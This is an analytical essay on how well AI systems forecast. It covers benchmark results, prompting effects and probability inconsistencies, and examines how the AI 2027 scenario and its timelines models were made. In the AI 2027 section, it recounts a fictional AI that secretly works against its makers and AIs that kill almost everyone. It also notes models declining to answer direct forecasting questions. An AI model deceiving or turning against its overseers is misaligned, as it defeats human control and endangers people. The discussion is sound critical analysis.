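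In one test, the software started from relations among six countries on 1 January 2021 and allowed up to five events. Across the eight scenarios it returned, five of the 15 pairs of countries went to war. Three of the 15 pairs actually went to war in the next five years, and all three were among those five. Five pairs picked at random would include all three only about 2% of the time. But some pairs were already hostile, and Abdelwahed and colleagues wrote up the test after the wars, when they knew which kinds of event had mattered. In a second test, on shipping through the Suez Canal, the scenarios included the blockage of March 2021 and the diversions from the Red Sea, but not the factory stoppages of January 2024. This kind of software finds combinations of events that an analyst would miss, but it can't add an event that nobody listed.

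### From retrieved news to a probability

A model's training data ends months before anyone uses the model, so a forecasting system has to supply recent evidence. The company Cassi AI runs one of the most accurate systems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, the system breaks a question into sub-questions, writes search queries, and filters the results for relevance and date. Several models then make forecasts, and another reads their reasoning and produces the final forecast.

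Many systems also ask the same model several times and average the answers, because they vary from run to run. Averaging reduces this random variation but leaves any error that all the runs share, so a stable average can still be inaccurate. If the errors of separate runs have a correlation of 0.8, averaging five runs removes 16% of the error variance, and averaging a hundred removes just under 20%.

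### Scores in 2026

Language models' forecasting accuracy has improved quickly. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters still beat every model on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasts about real events. The best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101. By July 2026, the institute could no longer statistically distinguish several systems from the superforecasters. The test of equal accuracy gave p = 0.41 for Cassi's system, about 0.15 for two from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

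The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it used a statistical adjustment to compare them with predictions from systems that answered different questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving systems with a human baseline fixed in 2024. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

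A further problem with ForecastBench's market questions is that forecasters receive the current market price with each question. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The copier line* that by 11 August none of the 527 forecasters tested had beaten that price by more than chance would explain. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Equal scores on those questions may mainly mean that both stayed close to the price, which a planner with a new scenario does not have.

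Metaculus compares human forecasters with automated ones (bots) on the same questions at the same time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026) reports the score of a team of leading bots against the site's professional forecasters. A score of zero means equal accuracy, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
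| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The gap in summer 2026 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). In the individual rankings, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten the season before. Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to anyone. De Neufville (2026) found in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that bots held first place and five of the top ten places on 20 August. He works with a company that makes one of the bots, but the leaderboard is public.

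These results are for specialised systems. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, general-purpose models without such additions were approaching the accuracy of the Metaculus crowd in May 2026 but still well behind the professionals.

### Long-range and conditional questions

Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions that resolve within weeks or months. A planner who wants a probability for 2035 has no comparable record for either models or people.

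Checking a model's answers against one another is a partial substitute. Paleka and colleagues built 3,000 sets of logically related questions that resolve by 2028, which anyone can use now to test a forecaster's consistency. On questions with known answers, forecasters with more consistent conditional and joint probabilities also had better Brier scores, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.71 on two sets of questions. But adjusting a model's answers to make them consistent did not reliably improve its accuracy, and a forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes several of the checks.

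Scenarios also depend on conditional probabilities, such as the chance that a government gains new powers if model weights are stolen. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Researchers he spoke to in November expected gradual improvement and still rated models below the best superforecasters.

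Causal questions are even harder. If thefts and new powers tend to occur together, the reason may be a third factor, such as a crisis with China, but a minister wants to know what the powers themselves would change. The institute is studying this with Freeciv, a computer strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows.

Alexander notes that human and machine forecasters have also underestimated AI progress every year. In one of his examples, from summer 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that during the year AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics. A safety office that asks a model about AI capabilities may get the same underestimate it would have got from superforecasters.

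### Asking for a story instead of a forecast

An early experiment suggested that a model forecasts better when it writes fiction. Pham and Cunningham (2024), in *Can Base ChatGPT be Used for Forecasting without Additional Optimization?*, tested two versions of ChatGPT in spring 2023 whose training data ended in September 2021. Some prompts asked directly who would win each of the main Oscars in 2022. Others asked for a scene in which a family watches the ceremony and the presenter announces the winner. Research assistants ran each prompt 100 times.

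Asking the newer version, GPT-4, for a story instead of a direct answer raised the share of runs naming the right Best Actor from 19% to 97%. For Best Actress the share rose from 13% to 42%, and for Best Picture only from 2% to 18%. Much of the improvement came from GPT-4 giving an answer at all. When asked directly about Best Actor, it declined to choose or gave several names in about three-quarters of the runs, and 19 of the other 26 runs were right. Refusals don't explain all of the improvement, because only 13 of about 60 direct answers on Best Actress were right, a much lower rate than in the stories. However, a hundred runs about one award test only one outcome.

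The details of the story also changed the numbers. GPT-4 refused to forecast inflation directly and did poorly when the story's speaker was an unnamed economist. When the speaker was Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, the spread of answers included consumers' actual inflation expectations in every month. Mentioning Russia's invasion of Ukraine made Powell's figures lower and less accurate, although the invasion was real and relevant.

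Later work found the opposite effect. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) gave 12 models the same news summaries under both kinds of prompt. The story prompt asked for a script, set on the day the question resolved, in which Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock discuss what happened. On the main set of 334 Metaculus questions, 11 of the 12 models did worse with the story. The Brier score of OpenAI's o3 worsened from 0.135 to 0.199, where answering 50% every time would score 0.25. On a smaller set of 130 questions, its score worsened less, from 0.138 to 0.154. These models answered direct questions, so the story was no longer needed to get around refusals. The script also presented the two experts as never wrong, which may have contributed to the worse scores. The result gives planning teams a good reason to request the story and the number separately.

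### Conjunctions, totals and headlines

Models make some of the same errors as people. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option it is offered. The question was whether a person was more likely to have a certain job, or to have that job and belong to an activist group. Jev chose correctly in all 500 runs with the original wording, but wrongly in all 500 with an edited version, with an average confidence of about 95%. The original is among the best-known problems in psychology, so Jev may have learned its answer without learning the rule that two things together can't be more likely than one of them alone. A team testing its own model should therefore write new problems.

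When a language model estimates the probability of each possible outcome separately, the total may be above or below 1, depending on the model. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports a test in which models were asked separately for the probability of each of three labels, exactly one of which was correct. Jev's probabilities added up to 1.14 on average, an excess that support theory would also predict for people, while Qwen3.8-27B's added up to only 0.71. A correction designed to lower totals that are too high in human forecasts would make Qwen's answers worse.

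*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures inconsistency by the profit a gambler could guarantee by betting against a model's probabilities. In one case, a model gave probabilities of 40% and 38.3% to two neighbouring ranges for a share's return, but 81.7% to the combined range. A gambler who buys a bet on each range and sells a bet on the combined range gains 3.3 cents per dollar of payout, whatever the share does. Across 15 models, the average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2% to 19.9% of the total stake, and it was larger when questions linked two shares or several days.

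Andrews and Sarkar also varied the information in the prompt. Adding a summary of how often past returns had fallen in each range made the model's probabilities more consistent with each other. Adding a news headline about the company made them much less consistent, and irrelevant details could increase the inconsistency tenfold. These results suggest that giving an estimator the full text of a scenario may make its probabilities less consistent. They don't test the effect of vividness, because the researchers didn't measure whether the headline raised the probabilities.

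### A copy that has not read the story

With a language model, separation by information doesn't require a second team, because a new session starts without the text of the last one. One copy can write the story of the stolen weights, another can turn it into events A and B, and a third can estimate their probabilities from the events' wording and the evidence alone. The separation fails if the third copy finds the published story online or if the story was in its training data.

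The same arrangement makes it easy to compare the effect of a story with the effect of its bare argument. The office could run the estimator 200 times with the events and evidence, 200 times with the argument added, and 200 times with the whole narrative. The result would apply to that model and not to human readers, but the office could use it to choose which version to give the estimator.

Isolation also has a drawback. In *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, Kotawala (2026) describes a question about which sector would produce the year's largest stock-market flotation by an American AI start-up. Four language-model estimators each received one possible answer. None was told that the four answers covered every case, and their probabilities added up to 250%. In Kotawala's tests, telling the models about the other outcomes didn't solve the problem, and neither did asking another model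 to combine the answers. The problem was solved by a calculation that moves the probabilities the shortest possible distance to a consistent set, which here means taking about 37 points off each. In most types of question, the calculation also improved the Brier score. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) warns that such a repair can make a good forecast worse in order to correct a bad one, and recommends using the evidence and reasoning behind each number to decide which to change.

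Arithmetic cannot fix a gap that the writer and the estimator share. Two copies of one model have the same training data, so if the first never produces theft as a route to government control, the second probably won't either, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Models from different companies may help, but they learn from much of the same public text. Adding more models does not solve the problem. In the summer Metaculus tournament, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, while a team of the best ten scored −0.26, though many of the 274 may just have been weak forecasters.

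The office can look for shared gaps by having a few people write scenarios before they see the model's. If a third of the scenarios people wrote match none of the model's thirty, the office should expect the model's estimates to leave those scenarios out too.

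## AI 2027: one team doing both jobs

In April 2025 a small nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which became the best-known scenario about advanced AI. *AI 2027* describes, month by month, how AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and far surpass people by the end of that year. Members of the same team also estimated when this would happen. They have since published a good deal about how they did both jobs, so the project is an unusually well-documented case of weak separation.

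### How the team wrote the story

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that trains AI agents to speed up its own research. China steals the weights of one of its models in February 2027. In March OpenBrain has a superhuman coder, an AI that matches the best human at the coding in AI research, works faster, and is cheap enough to run in many copies. By December it has superintelligence. Between March and December, its researchers find signs that the newest model is working against them, someone leaks their memo to the *New York Times*, and a committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to slow down. In one ending the committee decides not to, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the company switches to a safer design, and its AIs do what people want.

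Eli Lifland, a forecaster on the team, described the work in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026). He wrote the first draft in early 2024 with some help from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who supplied the vision. Thomas Larsen joined later that year, and Romeo Dean worked part-time. Scott Alexander, a blogger, rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging. The team started at the present day and kept asking what would happen next until it reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. It also drew on about 25 role-played games and comments from more than 100 people.

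The AI 2027 team wrote the disaster ending first, without aiming for a particular outcome. They added the hopeful ending partly to show what success would require, and partly because they worried that a single ending would make them look too sure of themselves. They tried to write a version in which the world slows down for long enough to solve the safety problem properly, but couldn't think of a political path to it that seemed realistic. Lifland considers that failure one of the project's useful results. The hopeful ending they published depends on a slowdown of a few months happening to be enough.

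### Who supplied the numbers

Five supplements forecast computing power, security, AI systems' goals, when superhuman coders will arrive, and how fast AI will progress after that (the "takeoff"). Dean made the computing power and security forecasts, and Lifland worked on the timing and takeoff forecasts.

The team wrote the story and made its forecasts partly at different times, and the later forecasts changed the story little. The team finished much of the computing forecast early and used its numbers in the story. The timing and takeoff forecasts came late, when moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting, so the team made few changes. The takeoff forecast did affect the spacing of the milestones, but Lifland told AXRP that these forecasts otherwise served mainly to explain the team's reasoning.

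In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) did include outsiders, publishing their own estimates next to those of FutureSearch, a forecasting company. One of their models starts from the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, then adds the time needed to close the remaining gaps, such as handling huge codebases. Each forecaster then adjusted the result for factors outside the model, such as geopolitics. The medians for a superhuman coder were as follows:

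| Forecaster | Median from the model | Median after adjustment | 80% range after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic | 2027 | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 |
| Lifland | 2028 | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |
| FutureSearch | 2032 | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 |

The forecasters disagreed most about the feedback gap. Programmers often work from a vague request, without tests that tell them whether the code is right. FutureSearch estimated that AI would need about 18 months to learn to do this, while Lifland estimated 6 months and Jurkovic 3. Schwarz explains in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* that a task that takes people six months may take about as long to check or turn into training data.

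However, FutureSearch was not an independent check on the whole project. Its forecasters adapted models that Kokotajlo and Lifland had explained to them in person in Berkeley. They also knew the story, which they found far-fetched.

### The year in the title

Kokotajlo, the lead author, had a median of 2027 for artificial general intelligence when the team began drafting in January 2024. The team defines artificial general intelligence as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. By February 2025 he had moved his median to 2028, mainly because he was convinced by the forecasting work's argument about benchmarks and gaps. The team kept the 2027 date in the story.

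Kokotajlo and colleagues explained in a footnote to the original edition that the scenario showed "something like our mode", meaning the most likely single year, and that their medians were somewhat later. The mode and median can be far apart when a forecast has a long tail. Suppose someone gives AGI an 8% chance of arriving before 2027, then 17% in 2027, 13% in 2028, 11% in 2029 and 9% in 2030, with the rest spread over later years. The mode is 2027, even though there is an 83% chance that AGI arrives in a different year. The median is 2030, when the cumulative probability first passes 50%.

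The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives a history of two authors' medians for AGI.

| Date | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 (first draft begins) | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lifland began drafting a story about 2027 when his own median was 11 years later. His median fell by seven years while he worked on it. This fits the idea that imagining a future makes it seem more likely, but Kokotajlo's median moved slightly later, and Lifland had other reasons for his change. He cites the results of early models and surprisingly good scores on RE-Bench. He no longer remembers the full reason for a three-year drop in mid-2024, but thinks it was partly that he was spending a lot of time around people who expected AGI sooner.

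### One story and no odds

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that the team described only one scenario and didn't estimate how likely others would be, which leaves readers with nothing to weigh it against. (He acknowledges the second ending in a footnote but discusses only the darker one.) He suspects that the team chose the story to make a particular nightmare vivid, rather than by working through a decision tree with probabilities on its branches.

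Marcus is right that the project offers no set of futures with probabilities attached. Its supplements give ranges for individual milestones, and he calls the supplement on superhuman coding thoughtful, but a reader can't easily use those ranges to work out the probability of a whole scenario.

His own estimate is much weaker. He supposes that the story needs eight independent things to happen, gives each a 5% chance, which he considers generous, and gets 0.05⁸, or about four in a hundred billion. The result depends almost entirely on the 5%. At 50% each, it would be 0.4%, which is 100 million times larger. Like other estimates of long chains, his can also mislead by treating the steps as independent and leaving out other routes to the same outcome.

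Lifland agrees that many of the details are unlikely. He recalls putting only a 10% or 20% chance on the goals that the story's AIs develop, because any specific guess about them would be improbable. The team wrote concretely anyway because vague claims about the future are hard to check or dispute, and because writing everything out raised questions they hadn't considered. *AI 2027* compares the exercise to the US military gaming out a war over Taiwan.

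Lifland also told AXRP why a writer shouldn't just choose the most likely event at each step. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, it probably won't happen in any given month, but the chance that it happens at least once in 24 months is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or 52%. A story that included only the most likely event each month would therefore leave out something that is more likely than not to happen. He thinks the team should perhaps have included more strange events, though critics would then have attacked each of them.

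The team offered prizes for alternative scenarios, which could have produced the set Marcus wanted, with different people imagining each future. Some people sent entries, but they disappointed Lifland.

### The curve behind the dates

In June 2025 titotal, the forum writer who later criticised LEAP's question about vote shares, published a long critique of the timing models. One of them extends METR's measure of the longest tasks, in human working time, that AI can do with 80% success. Lifland and Jurkovic started this "time horizon" at 15 minutes and had it double every 4.5 months. They also gave a probability of 45% and 40% respectively to faster growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On that assumption, n doublings take

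4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months.

The total never exceeds 45 months, however large n becomes, so the time horizon becomes infinite in less than four years wherever it starts. Lifland's median estimate of the horizon a superhuman coder would need was ten years, or about 20,000 working hours. Reaching that from 15 minutes takes 16.3 doublings, or 37 months. If the horizon had started at 15 seconds, one-sixtieth as long, the result would have come less than 4 months later on this curve, compared with almost 27 months later with a steady doubling time. These figures leave out the model's other adjustments, such as for AI speeding up research. The forecast date therefore depends mostly on the choice of curve and barely on how good AI is today. titotal objected that the team had little evidence for this curve and had treated the 10% as certain.

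Lifland defends the curve's general shape by arguing that if AI eventually beats the best humans at tasks of every length, its time horizon must become infinite at some point, which steady doubling can never produce. But he concedes that it is very hard to say how sharply the curve should bend. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues that the alternative to modelling is "vibes", and that vibes with a model are better than vibes alone. That is a fair defence of building a model, but it doesn't justify much confidence in the model's dates, which came largely from the same intuitions.

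The team corrected several things. In May 2025, after feedback, Lifland revised both models, which moved his median from 2027 to 2029 in one and from 2028 to 2030 in the other. In the revised models, the chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 was still roughly 25–40%. After titotal's later critique, the team dropped one of its arguments for the faster curve, admitted that a graph it had tweeted did not represent the model well, and paid titotal $500. It later disclosed a coding error that had shifted one model's median by about nine months, and in December 2025 it published a new model.

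Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) go further in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, writing that relying on time horizons has "huge weaknesses", partly because people disagree so strongly about the shape of the curve. They now also extrapolate from AI companies' revenue and from how much AI speeds up programmers, which they weight most heavily. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him almost the same date, but he had chosen the inputs for all three. The team acknowledges that it may have unconsciously leaned towards its existing views, although it mostly avoided looking at the results before choosing the inputs.

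### How the story has compared with events

The story is specific enough for the team to grade its predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* estimated in early 2026 that progress on quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the story's pace. Counting each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but the team preferred to average by category because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power. By August 2026 its estimate was 70–90%. At 75% of the story's pace, an event that the story places 24 months after publication would happen after 32 months.

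Most of the qualitative predictions for 2025 also held up, though the authors admit that some were easy or already true. One miss was that the story put OpenBrain's American rivals 3 to 9 months behind, while the real lead was at most about two months. The section on mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", was less accurate. It predicted that China's government would start merging the country's AI research into a single project, but the team saw no sign of this by August.

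FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update*, from April 2026, found more striking parallels. In the scenario, a model trained to write code becomes skilled at hacking as a side effect, and OpenBrain later keeps a more capable model to itself. Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model had learned to hack in much the same way, and limited access to the model to about 40 organisations.

Other parallels are looser. In the story, OpenBrain's government contracts grow and people sympathetic to AI safety lose their positions. In reality, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused some of its terms, and a judge blocked the designation. FutureSearch counts this as a resemblance, but a sceptic could as easily call it a miss, since the government clashed with a leading company instead of drawing closer to it. FutureSearch says that a story is hard to score. It also co-wrote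 the timing forecast, so both published reviews come from people involved in the project.

Even a good match between the story and real events should only modestly change the probability of the story's later events. Suppose a planner had given a 20% chance to an AI takeoff as fast as the story's. Suppose also that she thought the story's first 16 months had a 60% chance of matching events about this well if such a takeoff was coming, and a 40% chance if it wasn't. The match raises her odds from 1:4 to 1.5:4, which is a probability of 27%. After listing those parallels, FutureSearch moved its median forecast for the arrival of superhuman coders by only a year, from 2032 to 2031.

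Checking the early chapters of AI 2027 tests the least disputed part of the story. For 2025 and 2026, the authors mostly extended existing trends in computing power and benchmark scores. The later chapters depend on AI greatly speeding up AI research and on a model secretly working against its makers. Someone could be right about the trends and wrong about both of these developments. The reviews also can't show whether the authors' probabilities were well calibrated, because most statements in the story have no probability attached.

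### What readers took from it

Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks. Lifland thinks the title led readers to focus on the date more than the team had expected. Some took 2027 as the claim, and others were annoyed to learn that it wasn't the team's median estimate.

Several news organisations treated 2027 as a firm prediction. When the team published its new model, *Inc.* ran the headline "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027—Now He's Changing His Timeline". Kokotajlo had not been confident of any year, and in the scenario people survive until 2030. The AI Futures Project lists similar errors in the *Guardian* and the *Daily Mirror*. Some reports also compared the earlier estimate of the most likely year with a new median, which made the change look about a year larger than it was. Others attributed Lifland's dates to Kokotajlo because the new website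 showed Lifland's settings by default.

*AI 2027* had made these mistakes easier. Its introduction began with "We predict", called the story the team's "best guess" and gave predictive accuracy as the goal, while the remark about the mode was in a footnote. The website's introduction did not state the point about the mode plainly until November 2025. A newspaper column at publication, The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), was similarly mixed, with "forecast" in its headline but a "detailed fictional scenario" described in its text.

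Marcus mentions that Vice President JD Vance claimed to have read the story, and AI Futures Project records that Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. Neither fact shows that an official took 2027 as a forecast or changed a policy because of the story.

People disagree about whether the attention did any good. Marcus agrees that governments are unprepared, but he argues that such stories help AI companies raise money and encourage hawks in Washington and Beijing. titotal worried that people would base major life decisions on a poorly supported model. *The practical value of flawed models* defends those readers, arguing that someone who is extremely uncertain about AI should still take the possibility of AGI in their lifetime seriously, and that the far larger number of people who do nothing are making the worse mistake. That is a good reason to prepare for AGI,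 but it applies equally whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2040.

### What separation would have changed

With stricter separation by stage, the team would have finished the timing forecast early enough to rewrite the story, and Kokotajlo's move to 2028 could have changed the dates. The team would still have needed to choose a year, because Lifland's median was 2031 and a story can have only one date. It could also have kept 2027 and printed that year's probability in one line under the title. However, doing all the forecasting first would have meant a second round of estimates after the draft, because the team discovered how hard it was to reach a good outcome only by trying to write one.

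For one milestone, the team did get estimates from outsiders, and FutureSearch's median was 2033, five years later than Jurkovic's. The team could also have asked outsiders for the probabilities of the later steps, including the theft, the takeoff and the model's betrayal, which would have answered much of Marcus's complaint. But FutureSearch's estimate appeared in a supplement to *AI 2027*, and the scenario itself did not change. Outside estimates can affect a scenario only if its writers agree beforehand how they will respond when the estimators disagree with them, such as by moving the date or printing the lower probability beside their own.

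Separation by information would have changed FutureSearch's task the most. Its forecasters worked from the authors' list of gaps, so if the list missed one, all their forecasts were likely to be too early, except to the extent that they allowed for unknown problems. A separate group could have received only the definition of a superhuman coder and the evidence, including METR's data, and chosen its own method. If that group had also arrived at about 2028, the estimate would have had much stronger support than it gets from forecasters who share a model. But the group might have given a date that was much too late, since generalist forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. The team could have checked for this by giving the group the authors' model afterwards and asking which parts of it, if any, changed their estimate.
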